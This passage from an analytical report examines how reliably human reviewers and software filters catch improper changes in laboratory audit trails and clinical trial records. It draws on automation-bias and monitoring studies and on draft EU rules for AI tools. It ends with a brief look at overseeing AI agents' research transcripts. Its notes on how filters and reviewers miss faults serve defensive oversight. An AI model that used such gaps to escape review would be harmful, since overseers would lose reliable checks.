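Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, is closely related to complacency. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

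| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not predict how often reviewers would accept a wrong green mark, because the AI product was simulated and gave an opinion on a difficult judgment. A green mark reports a simpler fact, whether anyone changed the data, and a laboratory can validate that the software reports it correctly. The experiment is closer to cases where software rates how serious an event is, like the deviation tool whose ratings a European drug company's quality team approved one by one. It also suggests that experience gives only partial protection.

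### From clocks and X-rays to audit trails

None of the experiments above tested people reviewing laboratory audit trails, so their miss rates should not be applied directly to reviewers. How well the findings transfer depends on the task.

The vigilance decrement is the weakest match for audit trail review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that a double step of Mackworth's pointer is gone in a moment, while screening images remain until the reader moves on. Audit trail entries also remain, and a reviewer can take a break or go back to an earlier line. Mackworth's result therefore does not establish that reviewers tire after 30 minutes of reading, though they may well do so.

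The low-prevalence effect is a better match, because it occurs with images that stay on the screen and among experts who rely on their training. There is also a small link to reading. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) includes a repeated word in a carefully proofread email among its examples of looking at something and failing to see it.

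But reviewing an audit trail takes more knowledge than finding a T among L shapes. KVK-Tech's second reviewer may have missed a badly integrated impurity peak because they didn't know what correct integration looked like. If so, their d′ was low. It can even be zero, as when a reviewer doesn't have the balance printout and so cannot tell a false "Typing error" from a true one, however suspicious they are.

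Participants in many of the experiments also learned after each answer whether they were right, whereas an audit trail reviewer seldom does. In the studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells that Caruso and colleagues describe, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. When people sort items one at a time without feedback, rarity can instead make them count more things as targets. This gives some reason to expect a smaller effect among reviewers. But Dewis and colleagues found the effect without giving feedback, and reviewers can learn from their colleagues that faults are rare.

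Nobody knows how rare improper entries are, and the rate also depends on whether one counts entries or whole records. If one entry in 1,000 is improper, the faults fall at random, and each record has 50 entries, then about 5 per cent of records (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) contain at least one improper entry. A reviewer who judges whole records therefore faces a prevalence of about 5 per cent, while one who judges entries separately faces 0.1 per cent. Under the model above, the second reviewer would have a much stronger reason to answer "nothing wrong", though both are reading the same audit trail.

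## What studies of full and targeted record checking found

Clinical trials offer better evidence than laboratories on what people find when they check regulated records in bulk. Drug companies have traditionally had staff check most of the values in a trial's database, and researchers have compared this with lighter checking.

Hospital staff in a trial write a patient's measurements in the medical record, which is the source, then copy the values the trial needs into a case report form, now usually electronic. In source data verification, a monitor working for the trial's sponsor compares the form with the source. If the source gives a blood pressure of 142 and the form has 124, the monitor raises a query and the hospital corrects the form. The monitor won't find the error if a nurse misread the gauge, because both records contain the same wrong number.

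Source data verification is slow and expensive. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that it takes up 25 to 40 per cent of a trial's costs (*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*). In a prostate cancer trial, two experienced data managers needed an average of 51 minutes per participant, and one of their difficulties was the knowledge required to interpret medical records (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*).

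### How many values verification changes

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. In the median study, verification led to corrections in 1.1 per cent of values. All methods together, including automatic software checks and later reviews by data managers, corrected about 3.7 per cent.

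The researchers attributed a correction to verification if the correction followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after the monitor's check and no other query explained it. Later reviews might have caught some of the same errors, so 1.1 per cent may overstate what verification added. Most of the researchers worked for drug companies in TransCelerate, an industry group that had developed an alternative to full verification. Others worked for Medidata, which sells trial software and supplied the data. The researchers had an interest in the result, though later evidence points the same way.

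I-SPY COVID, a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19, had no monitoring visits while it was enrolling patients, so it relied on a short daily checklist, central review and, at some hospitals, automatic transfer of laboratory results. One of the funders later demanded extensive verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this verification covered 333 of the 1,111 patients and changed 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36 per cent. The recorded day of recovery changed in nine instances, but no patient's outcome changed between death and recovery. The work took 61,073 person-hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 for each changed field.

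A low correction rate can mean that the data were good or that the monitors missed a lot. If a share q of values is wrong and monitors catch a share s of those, they correct q × s of all values. A rate of 1.1 per cent would fit a database with 1.2 per cent of its values wrong and monitors who catch 92 per cent of them, or one with 4.4 per cent wrong and monitors who catch a quarter. Hamidi and colleagues looked for studies that could be used to distinguish these cases, but none of the 28 relevant articles they found had measured verification against known right answers.

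Verification seems more useful for finding events that nobody entered. Software can flag a missing blood pressure because it leaves a blank, but an unreported side effect leaves no gap, much like a trial injection saved in another folder. Sheetz and colleagues found that in the median study, hospitals recorded 7.5 per cent of adverse events (harms that patients suffer during a trial) within a day of the monitor's first check of the relevant patient visit, and 11.8 per cent within seven days. For serious adverse events, the shares were only 1.7 and 3.6 per cent. Some of the late entries had other causes, such as slow laboratory results.

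### Whether the corrections change a trial's result

*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) used data from a trial that had enrolled 533 patients with advanced cancer at 75 British centres. Towards the end of the trial, its managers decided to verify all the important data for every patient, and the monitors' values went into a separate database. The researchers ran the analysis on both the original data and the monitors' version. In the table, ratios above 1 favour the experimental treatment, and the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

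| Outcome | Without verification | With full verification |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths recorded | 469 | 498 |
| Overall survival, hazard ratio | 1.18 (0.99 to 1.42) | 1.18 (0.99 to 1.41) |
| Tumour response, odds ratio | 2.45 (1.49 to 4.04) | 1.67 (1.04 to 2.68) |

Verification added 29 deaths and changed 13 dates of death, two by exactly one year, but the main result stayed the same. The errors were split about equally between the two treatment groups, so they largely cancelled out.

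Tumour response changed much more. The experimental treatment did better in both databases, but its apparent benefit was far smaller after verification, mostly because the two databases contained different CT scans. The verified figure is not clearly the better one. The monitors found 125 scans that the original database lacked, but missed 35 that it had. They also failed to notice that four patients were ineligible, although the original data already showed this.

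The researchers estimated that verifying survival data from hospital notes cost £21,412, while matching patients to the national death register cost about £2,023 and gave almost the same result. The register was also independent of the hospitals' reporting to the trial.

This was one trial, and its main outcome was death, which is hard to misjudge. Hamidi and colleagues describe an observational study in which the errors that verification found would have affected the results. Its data had been checked little beforehand, whereas some of the studies that found no effect had already cleaned theirs. *The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference* reports that auditors of a multiregional database of HIV clinics found errors that computer-generated error reports had not flagged.

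### Intensive and risk-based monitoring compared

The best direct test is ADAMON, a German-led experiment that Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) report in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to two kinds of monitoring. At some sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the others, they checked every patient's consent but verified key data for only a sample, usually at least 20 or 50 per cent of patients, depending on the risk and on any problems at the site.

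Auditors who did not know which method a site had used then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They looked for major violations that monitoring had not corrected, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or failing to report a serious adverse event.

The auditors found at least one violation in 64 per cent of patients under extensive monitoring and 59 per cent under the lighter method. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two rates were nearly equal. Based on the confidence interval, extensive monitoring could reduce the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as the lighter method.

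About 60 per cent of patients had violations, though, so the lighter method had only matched a rather ineffective one. Many of the violations were lapses such as an undated consent form or an ignored rule for adjusting the dose, rather than copying errors. A monitor can report a missed blood test, but by then it is too late to do it. The researchers saw no consistent fall in violations among patients who joined a site later, so the monitors' reports did not seem to teach staff to avoid violations. They partly blamed needlessly complicated trial protocols.

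Extensive monitoring did seem better at finding unreported serious adverse events. The auditors found 23 events that had never been reported at the extensively monitored sites (3.0 per 100 audited patients) and 50 at the other sites (5.8 per 100). These figures are unadjusted, and the mix of trials differed between the groups, but the difference is consistent with what Sheetz and colleagues found about missing events.

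ADAMON also gives a rough idea of how much monitors miss. Monitors and auditors both checked the consent process for 1,402 patients. The monitors reported a problem for 432 of them, and the auditors found one for another 76. If the auditors missed nothing and the monitors raised no false alarms, the monitors missed 76 of 508, or 15 per cent. But more than a third of these patients had a consent problem, and monitors would probably miss a larger share if problems were rare, judging by the experiments on rare targets.

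A French study, OPTIMON, was designed to make a similar comparison. According to its registry record, as reproduced by the software company Veeva, it was a randomised trial with a planned 1,800 patients that would compare the drug industry's usual monitoring with a strategy based on each patient's level of risk. Brosteanu and colleagues still listed its results as forthcoming in 2017.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 systematic review, found only eight studies that had compared monitoring methods prospectively. Two large studies compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. In their combined results, the risk of a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring as with extensive monitoring (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The reviewers had moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring was not inferior.

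Another study in the review tested whether annual site visits added anything to central and local checks. Sites with visits had major or critical findings for 6.4 per cent of participants, compared with 3.8 per cent at sites without. The visits cost about $2 million, and none of the problems missed without them seriously affected patient safety or the trial's validity.

### Whether warning signs identify the worse sites

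A sponsor can more easily defend checking less if it knows where to look. Many academic trials use triggers, which are warning signs that a central team can see without visiting the site, such as late forms or an unusual rate of serious adverse events. In the TEMPER study, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (2018), Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested how well triggers work. They paired 42 sites that had set off triggers in three cancer trials with 42 similar sites that had set off few or none. Monitors visited both sites in each pair, usually within four weeks, and looked for serious problems that the central team had not already found.

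| Sites with at least one new problem | Triggered | Untriggered |
|---|---|---|
| Any major or critical problem | 88% | 81% |
| The same, leaving out re-consent | 86% | 60% |
| A critical problem | 36% | 19% |

The first row shows the main test, where the difference could easily be due to chance. The second row excludes failures to get patients' consent again after an update, usually one about a drug's safety. Because many of the updates were minor, an independent committee had recommended this analysis before anyone saw the results. On that measure the triggers did help, but most of the sites they did not flag also had a serious problem.

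Few individual triggers were informative. Slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations and the central team's "general concern" about a site had modest value. High recruitment and late forms, both common triggers, did not clearly predict problems. The trials had not tested their triggers before adopting them, and the researchers concluded that the approach was promising but needed refinement.

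A formal risk rating can also fail to predict which studies have the most problems. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* covers 43 studies monitored under the ADAMON scheme. The studies rated high-risk had fewer problems than the others, possibly because closer regulation had led their teams to plan more carefully. A high rating may still justify more checks, since an error in a dangerous trial can do more harm.

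### How regulators responded

The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6, never required full verification, but its 1996 version said that trials generally needed on-site monitoring and that central monitoring could be justified in "exceptional circumstances". According to Tudur Smith and colleagues, people often misinterpreted this, and site visits became routine.

In 2013 FDA advised sponsors to concentrate on the most critical data and processes. It considered this more likely to protect patients than routine visits to every site and "100% data verification", as Outsourcing-Pharma reported in *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014). The European Medicines Agency also encouraged risk-based monitoring in 2013. Both agencies gave this advice four years before ADAMON's randomised results were available.

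Before the COVID-19 pandemic, only 20 per cent of industry trials had reduced verification, according to figures cited by Hamidi and colleagues. Academic units had gone further with central monitoring. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that 36 of 37 British trials units surveyed in 2018 used it to guide or supplement site visits.

The latest version of the guideline, ICH E6(R3), was adopted on 6 January 2025 and took effect in the EU on 23 July. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, sponsors should identify the factors critical to a trial's quality and choose monitoring methods that suit its risks. Where relevant, they should also set acceptable ranges in advance, such as for the share of patients who miss a key measurement. A sponsor can still verify every value but would need a reason based on the trial's risks. IntuitionLabs reports that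 an annex adopted in June 2026 extends this approach to trials that use decentralised methods or real-world data.

### When the second checker already knows the answer

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, which resembles second-person review in a laboratory. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check.

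Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses in a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. In 3,296 cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as a calculated dose. Only 36 doses had an independent check. Where the rules required double-checking, it was not significantly associated with errors.

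With so few independent checks, the study could not establish whether those work better. There is a simple reason to expect it. Suppose each checker working alone misses a share m of errors, and the second simply accepts the first's answer in a share c of cases. The share that gets past both is:

m × [c + (1 − c) × m]

If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors and the second always works independently, 4 per cent of errors get through. If the second accepts the first's answer nine times out of ten, 18.4 per cent get through, only slightly fewer than with one checker.

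A laboratory reviewer usually sees the analyst's answer first. In the tablet example, the colleague would open a chromatogram with the lowered baseline already drawn and the reason "Baseline set wrongly" beside it. To check independently, the colleague would have to draw a baseline before seeing the analyst's baseline or reason. That takes longer, so a laboratory might reserve it for reintegrations that turn a fail into a pass.

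### Honest errors and deliberate changes

Most of the errors that verification corrects seem to be accidental copying errors. An audit trail reviewer also looks for deliberate changes, which can do far more damage because they all shift the result in the same direction.

In an invented trial, 200 patients take a new drug and 200 take a placebo, and their symptom scores have a standard deviation of 10. The drug group scores 1.0 point better on average, with a standard error of 1.0, so the difference could easily be chance. If 12 of the 400 scores are wrong by 20 points at random, the errors tend to cancel out and the expected difference stays at 1.0. But if someone adds 20 points to the scores of 12 patients on the drug, the difference grows by 12 × 20 / 200 = 1.2, to 2.2. That is about 2.1 standard errors, enough for most journals to call the result statistically significant. In both cases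 3 per cent of the scores are wrong, so a count of corrected values would not distinguish them.

The experiments on monitoring were also too small to measure how well it detects fraud. If one site in 1,000 invents data, there is about a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²¹³) that ADAMON's 213 sites included at least one that did. If the rate is one in 100, we would expect about two such sites, still far too few to compare the methods. Tudur Smith and colleagues note that their trial did not pay hospitals for each patient and gave them no obvious incentive for fraud.

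They also cite the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, in which one site fabricated data on 438 patients. On-site monitoring missed the fraud, and central monitoring found it first. Verification can miss such fraud because someone who invents a patient's results can write the same numbers in the medical record, so the two will agree. Central monitors can compare one site's data with data from all the others and look for unusual patterns.

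## Filtering, sampling and locking down systems instead of reading every entry

Trial sponsors reduced verification by checking a sample of the data and monitoring centrally for warning signs. Laboratories can read less of their audit trails in similar ways. At a 2021 conference, FDA official Quallyna Porte said that firms cannot simply turn on every trail and review all of it, because that is "a massive amount of information" (Redica Systems, *FDA Regulators Address Data Integrity and Lab Audit Trails*, 2021). She wanted firms to identify the critical trails and use a risk assessment to decide which to review and how often.

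Even a critical audit trail can hold more entries than anyone has time to read. A laboratory can instead use software to search for suspicious entries, have reviewers read a random sample, or set up the system so that analysts cannot make certain changes. The table shows how each substitute handles the four classes of fault.

| Class of fault | Exception report | Random sample | Locked settings |
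|---|---|---|---|
| Single-entry fault | Finds it if a rule describes it | Shows roughly how common it is | Prevent some, such as deletion inside the application |
| Mismatch | Finds it if the search covers both records | Finds it if the reader opens the other record | Can force every run into one folder |
| Pattern | Finds it if a rule counts the right thing | Seldom includes enough of the entries | Little effect |
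| Unrecorded fault | Misses it | Misses it | Can block deletion outside the application, but not a result that nobody enters |

### Exception reports

To set up an exception report, a laboratory lists the actions it considers abnormal, checks that the audit trail records each one in a searchable form, and writes a rule for it. For the tablet test, the rules might flag any baseline placed by hand, any recalculation that turns a fail into a pass, and any sample with more injections than the method allows. The baseline and recalculation rules would flag the entries at 11:31:05 and 11:31:09. The injection rule would catch the trial run at 08:40 only if the search covered the "Test" folder and the analyst had labelled the vial honestly. Sandra Boyd, another FDA official at the 2021 conference, suggested this kind of check before release to make sure nobody had injected a sample twice or made test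 injections.

Chromatography software can supply some of the flags. LCGC North America describes systems that label each peak with a two-letter code. BB means the software placed both ends of the baseline, while Bb means a chromatographer placed the trailing end. If the system can report that a whole run contains no manual integration, the reviewer can skip the entries on integration for that run. The magazine also suggests that quality assurance staff check logins, new accounts and configuration changes in separate audits instead of leaving them to second-person review.

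It allows review by exception for everything except the chromatograms, every one of which the reviewer must still look at on screen. Software can place a baseline badly without any manual change, and rules that flag manual changes would miss the error.

A laboratory has to validate the reports it builds, even if the supplier has tested the software. FDA warns that a firm cannot know whether its workflow runs correctly unless it validates the computer system for its intended use. MHRA wants customised reports locked after validation so that nobody can change them. Otherwise an analyst with the right access could hide a baseline change by editing the report's search instead of the audit trail.

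In *Important Questions and Answers concerning the Audit Trail Review*, Schumacher (2017) told webinar attendees that he thought the best approach was a report showing only critical data, but noted that a laboratory would have to pay for expensive programming. He also thought that hardly any chromatography system on the market at the time made review easy.

### What a filter finds and what it leaves behind

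Suppose 10 of the 100,000 entries in a month are improper. A rule catches 80 per cent of improper entries and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags:

0.80 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 8 + 1,000 = 1,008 entries

At two minutes each, reading them takes about 34 hours instead of 3,333. If the reader recognises 70 per cent of the improper entries among them, the laboratory finds five or six of the ten (0.70 × 8 = 5.6). Even a perfect reader would find only eight, because the other two are not among the entries being read.

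The laboratory can make the rule stricter or broader. The figures for the other two rules below are also invented, and the reader again recognises 70 per cent.

| Rule | Improper entries flagged | False alarm rate | Total flagged | Reading time | Improper entries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 105 | 3.5 hours | 3.5 |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 1,008 | 34 hours | 5.6 |
| Broad | 95% | 5% | 5,009 | 167 hours | 6.7 |

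Moving from the middle rule to the broad one adds 133 hours of review and finds about one more improper entry, assuming the reader catches 70 per cent of the improper entries flagged under each rule. That assumption favours the broad rule, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. About 1 in 20 of the entries flagged by the strict rule are improper, compared with 1 in 126 for the middle rule and 1 in 530 for the broad one. In practice, the extra hours might therefore turn up no more improper entries.

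It may also overstate how well the middle rule works. The signal detection model used earlier, with d′ = 3 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, predicts that the reader would miss more than half of the improper entries at that prevalence. The laboratory would then find about four of the ten.

### Random samples

A random sample needs less preparation. Someone other than the analyst selects entries in a way nobody can predict, and a reviewer checks each one against the data behind it. The laboratory has to make sure the list of entries is complete, because a run that left no entry cannot be sampled.

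If 1 per cent of entries are faulty, the probability that 299 random entries include at least one faulty entry is:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

Reading a sample of 299 entries takes about ten hours. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the laboratory can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its entries are faulty. But 1 per cent of 100,000 entries is 1,000, so there could still be several hundred improper changes. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who recognises only 70 per cent of faults would need to read 427 entries to give the same assurance.

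Samples are good for estimating how often common lapses occur. If 3 of the 299 sampled entries lack a reason for the change, the best estimate for the whole trail is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The laboratory could take another sample after retraining its analysts to see whether the rate had fallen.

If one entry among 100,000 has been altered, a random sample of 299 entries has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, someone would have to read 95,000 entries. With ten improper entries, the chance that the sample of 299 includes at least one is still only about 3 per cent. Sampling whole records makes a change easier to interpret, because the reviewer sees the moved baseline beside the new result, but the sample must still be very large to be likely to include the change. If each record has 50 entries, a sample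 of 299 of the laboratory's 2,000 records would have a 15 per cent chance of including the altered entry and would take nearly 500 hours to review.

Sampling is more likely to pick up changes by habitual offenders. If an analyst makes 100 improper changes a month, the chance that at least one appears in that month's sample is about 26 per cent, rising to 97 per cent over a year. One altered result can still put a bad batch on sale, so the laboratory also needs the risk-based reviews that PIC/S recommends.

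### Settings that stop people changing data

MHRA puts prevention first and treats the audit trail as a fallback for systems that cannot prevent unauthorised changes. Its examples of prevention include barcode scanners and direct connections between instruments, which remove the need to type data. If the balance in the tablet example had sent the weight straight to the software, nobody would have typed 251.0 mg, and the reviewer would have had no "Typing error" to investigate.

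PIC/S advises that ordinary users should not be able to set the system clock or delete files, and that administrators should normally come from outside the quality and production departments, for example from IT. In a small firm, one person may hold both an administrator account and a restricted one, but must use the restricted account for routine work, and the firm must record and approve everything done from the administrator account. Schumacher suggested protecting files on a laboratory computer by saving them under a user profile that the analyst cannot open. This is one of the few direct remedies for deletion outside the application, which filtering and sampling cannot detect because it leaves no audit trail entry.

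Analysts sometimes need to correct a baseline, and banning all such changes would leave the software's mistakes in the results. Schumacher proposes that the head of the laboratory authorise each reintegration in advance. The head then decides before the new result exists, but still has to judge the chromatogram.

The firm validates these settings by trying to do what they should prevent. A tester can log in with an analyst's account and try to delete an injection, change the clock and switch off automatic saving. PIC/S also wants periodic checks afterwards, because upgrades and small changes can add up. For these checks, systems should be able to list who has access.

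Locking down a system does not stop people who have administrator access. The FDA Group, a consultancy that sells audits, says it regularly finds shared administrator accounts at its clients. PIC/S warns that data waiting on an instrument's own computer before transfer are open to deletion or manipulation. Schumacher and PIC/S differ on who can safely hold administrator rights. In 2017, Schumacher accepted a head of laboratory as administrator, provided that person did not process analyses. In 2021, PIC/S advised against giving the role to quality control supervisors and managers. The Able case supports this stricter view, since Able's head of quality supervised the falsification.

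Locks cannot prevent an analyst from putting the wrong solution in a vial or miscounting colonies on a plate.

In a 2006 letter to Banner Pharmacaps, FDA insisted on second-person review of audit trails, particularly because the firm lacked controls against manipulation. FDA thought such a review "may well have detected" the manipulation at the site. Waters' slides *Empower Data Review and Approval* (2013) quote the letter. Waters sells chromatography software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

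### Who checks the filter

An exception report can fail without anyone noticing. If a software update renames an action from "Moved baseline" to "Edited baseline", a rule that searches for the old name will find nothing, and the reviewer will see the same empty report as after a perfect run. The laboratory therefore needs to retest the filter after every update, and the tester should ideally be someone who did not write the rules.

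One way to do this is to read a random sample of the entries the filter did not flag. In the example, there are 98,992 of these, and two are improper. A sample of 299 has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including either. Finding no improper entries in the sample would show that the filter is probably missing fewer than about 990, which is little reassurance when it has caught eight. Sampling could reveal that the filter overlooks something common, such as every reintegration on one instrument, but it cannot measure how often the filter misses rare faults.

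To test the filter, the laboratory needs seeded entries, which are improper changes planted on purpose. It should put them in a copy of the trail or in a dummy batch, because false entries in a real batch record would be a data integrity problem. A fixed search rule treats identical entries identically, so 300 copies of one fault test the filter little better than one copy does. The laboratory should instead plant different faults, such as a blank reason, a plausible but false reason, a changed weight, an extra injection in another folder, and a file deleted through the operating system. If the filter cannot detect the deleted file, the laboratory must deal with that fault in some other way.

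Reviewers are less consistent than software, so the number of test cases matters more when testing them. Suppose a laboratory plants 30 varied changes in copied records, runs the filter, and mixes the flagged entries with a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer reports 17 of the 30, the estimated detection rate for the filter and reviewer together is 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 37 to 75 per cent.

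A laboratory can also learn something without planting faults. PIC/S suggests that internal audits recheck a sample of data that staff have already verified, to see whether the routine check still works. If two people independently read the same flagged entries, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults there were:

Estimated total = (found by first reader × found by second reader) / found by both

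If one reviewer finds six faults, the other finds five, and four are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5. Together they have found seven distinct faults, so they have probably missed few of those that either was likely to notice. But if neither is trained to recognise a badly integrated peak, both will miss it and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also covers only the entries that the filter let through.

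These tests would give firms a concrete way to meet FDA's expectation that they prove their review is reliable. A laboratory would have to test the audit trail, the filter and the reviewer, since the reviewer can miss a change even when the trail records it and the filter flags it.

### A published scheme and its limits

The most detailed published scheme comes from staff of Pfizer, AbbVie, Merck and UCB working together in an industry consortium. PharmTech's *A Harmonized Approach to Performing a Risk Based Audit Trail Review* sets out their decision tree from September 2022. The laboratory first tries to prevent an undesirable action by technical means. If it cannot, it designs the data review, including the audit trail review, to detect that action. If it can do neither, which is rare, it consults IT and quality assurance about whether to use the system for regulated work.

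The scheme requires review only for high-impact data, which include at least batch release, clinical stability and cleaning tests. In an informal poll, the consortium's members rated method validation lower. Companies can also adjust how often they review based on the documented history of past reviews. This is risky unless the laboratory has tested its reviewers, because shallow reviews also produce a clean history, and the laboratory would then review less often because its reviewers had missed problems.

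The scheme is also ambiguous about system-level trails. Its text recommends reading them at least periodically to confirm that settings haven't changed since validation. In its decision tree, which BioPharm International (2022) also printed, a firm that has locked its security settings needs no system audit trail review. The text's advice is better, because the system trail may be the only record that an administrator unlocked a setting for an afternoon and then locked it again. APIC's *Data Integrity Best Practices Guide for API* (2022), from an association of drug-ingredient makers, also has separate sections on reviewing data trails and system trails.

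The PharmTech article describes what the companies recommend but does not measure how many improper changes their reviewers find or how many hours they save. It is good evidence that large companies consider targeted review practical, but not that targeted review detects more improper changes than reading every entry.

### AI as the filter

By 2026 the industry was discussing AI for this work. Anderson, in *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation*, reports on an industry panel whose members said that AI can speed up record review and trend analysis, provided firms validate it and keep people in charge of quality. This was the panellists' opinion, not a measured result. To assess an AI tool for audit trail review, a laboratory would need to know the share of improper entries it flags and its false alarm rate, as with any other filter.

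Time saved is a poor substitute for those figures. The middle rule in the example cuts reading time by 99 per cent, but a rule that flagged 1,008 entries at random would save just as much time and catch almost nothing. Accuracy can also mislead, because a tool that never flagged anything would still be right about 99,990 of the 100,000 entries, or 99.99 per cent.

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the draft European rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, went out for comment in July 2025 with the draft Annex 11. It covers models trained on data and used in critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, the draft would allow only static models that always give the same output for the same input, and would exclude models that keep learning during use, generative AI and large language models. If a firm uses generative AI for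 less critical work, qualified staff would have to take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

The draft Annex 22 would divide audit trail tools into three groups. An ordinary search rule is outside the annex because a programmer wrote it explicitly, although Annex 11 still applies. A firm could use a trained classifier with fixed settings after testing it. The firm presumably could not use a large language model to decide which entries a reviewer sees before batch release, since a wrong decision would directly affect data integrity. This last point is an inference from the draft's definition of critical use, because the draft does not mention audit trail review as an example.

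### Less testing in exchange for more checking

Two clauses of the draft cover models that advise a person who makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3, a firm that has reduced its testing of such a model must define the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process. Under clause 10.5, the firm must keep records of this work, and depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the operator may have to review or test every output. In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari, the consultant whose client's AI tool underrated deviations, describes this as trading less testing of the model for more monitoring of the operator. In his experience, the monitoring is harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that someone reviews consistently.

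The experiments on rare targets and automation bias suggest it is also a bad trade when improper entries are rare. A firm would be relying on people most for the task they find hardest, which is noticing an occasional error in output that is nearly always right. The people who approved the ratings at Bhandari's client missed such errors.

The trade makes little sense for a filter, because the model's outputs include the 98,992 entries it left unflagged as well as the 1,008 it flagged. A person who reviewed every output would be reading the whole trail.

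Clause 4.3 is more promising. It requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a laboratory that wanted to replace its audit trail reviewers with a classifier would first have to measure how well those reviewers perform. Under the draft, test data should also represent normal and rare cases, include enough of them for statistical confidence, and have labels that the firm has verified to a very high standard, for instance by having several experts label the data independently. People who have had access to the test data should not train the model unless they work alongside a colleague who has not had access.

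Collecting such data from real records would be slow. If 10 in every 100,000 entries are improper, a laboratory would need 3 million entries, or two and a half years of its records, to obtain 300 improper ones, and it would still have to find them all. Planting changes is the obvious solution, but the draft advises against generating test data and calls for a full justification of any exception. The clause seems to be aimed chiefly at AI-generated data. If the final text keeps it, regulators could usefully clarify that planted entries are acceptable when carefully designed.

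The exclusion of generative AI may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* web page about a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing it. The agency asked experts what human oversight firms would still need if they added guardrails to a model, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI even with both guardrails and oversight. Brendan Cuddy of the agency told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would consider judging models by their impact on the product instead of by whether their output can vary. The annex was still unfinished in late November, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

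### Conditions under which review has worked

Most of the successful reviews in the public record began by narrowing the search. Inspectors at Ava looked for runs from the vial positions that analysts reserved for trials. At the firm with deleted tests on sterile products, staff found 25 deletions once they searched for them. In the ADAMON trials, lighter monitoring did about as well as full verification, although neither did well.

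The fault also has to be recognisable from what the reader can see. A deleted seventh injection stands out when the procedure calls for six, and a copying error in a trial stands out when the reader has the hospital's own record to compare. Global Calcium's second analyst checked the colony counts on paper without looking at the plates, and so had nothing to compare them with. Reviewers can still miss a recognisable fault, as two officials did when they overlooked a failing oxygen result in the batch records.

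Reviewers need to know the method, be independent of the person they are checking, and have access to the original data. KVK-Tech's second reviewer passed a wrongly integrated peak. At Able, inspectors who did not report to the head of quality had access to the electronic files and found results that could not be seen in the printouts. The FDA Group has found companies where the audit trail was working but nobody knew how to open it.

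Finally, someone has to act on the finding before the firm relies on the result. The evidence for this comes mainly from failures, because inspection reports rarely mention a fault that a colleague corrected in time. KVK-Tech's batch stayed on the market for months after the missed integration error, and the oxygen supplier discovered its failing result only after shipping the gas.

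## How people check the records of AI-run research today

AI companies now have the same problem that laboratories have with audit trails, but on a larger scale. AI agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files and use other software over many steps, do much of their research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output, though the definition doesn't require that person to understand what they approve.

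### What an agent leaves behind

The fullest record of an agent's work is its transcript, which shows its messages, commands and tool results step by step. The agent also produces experiment logs, a written report and code changes. Programmers usually submit a code change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before merging it into the shared code.

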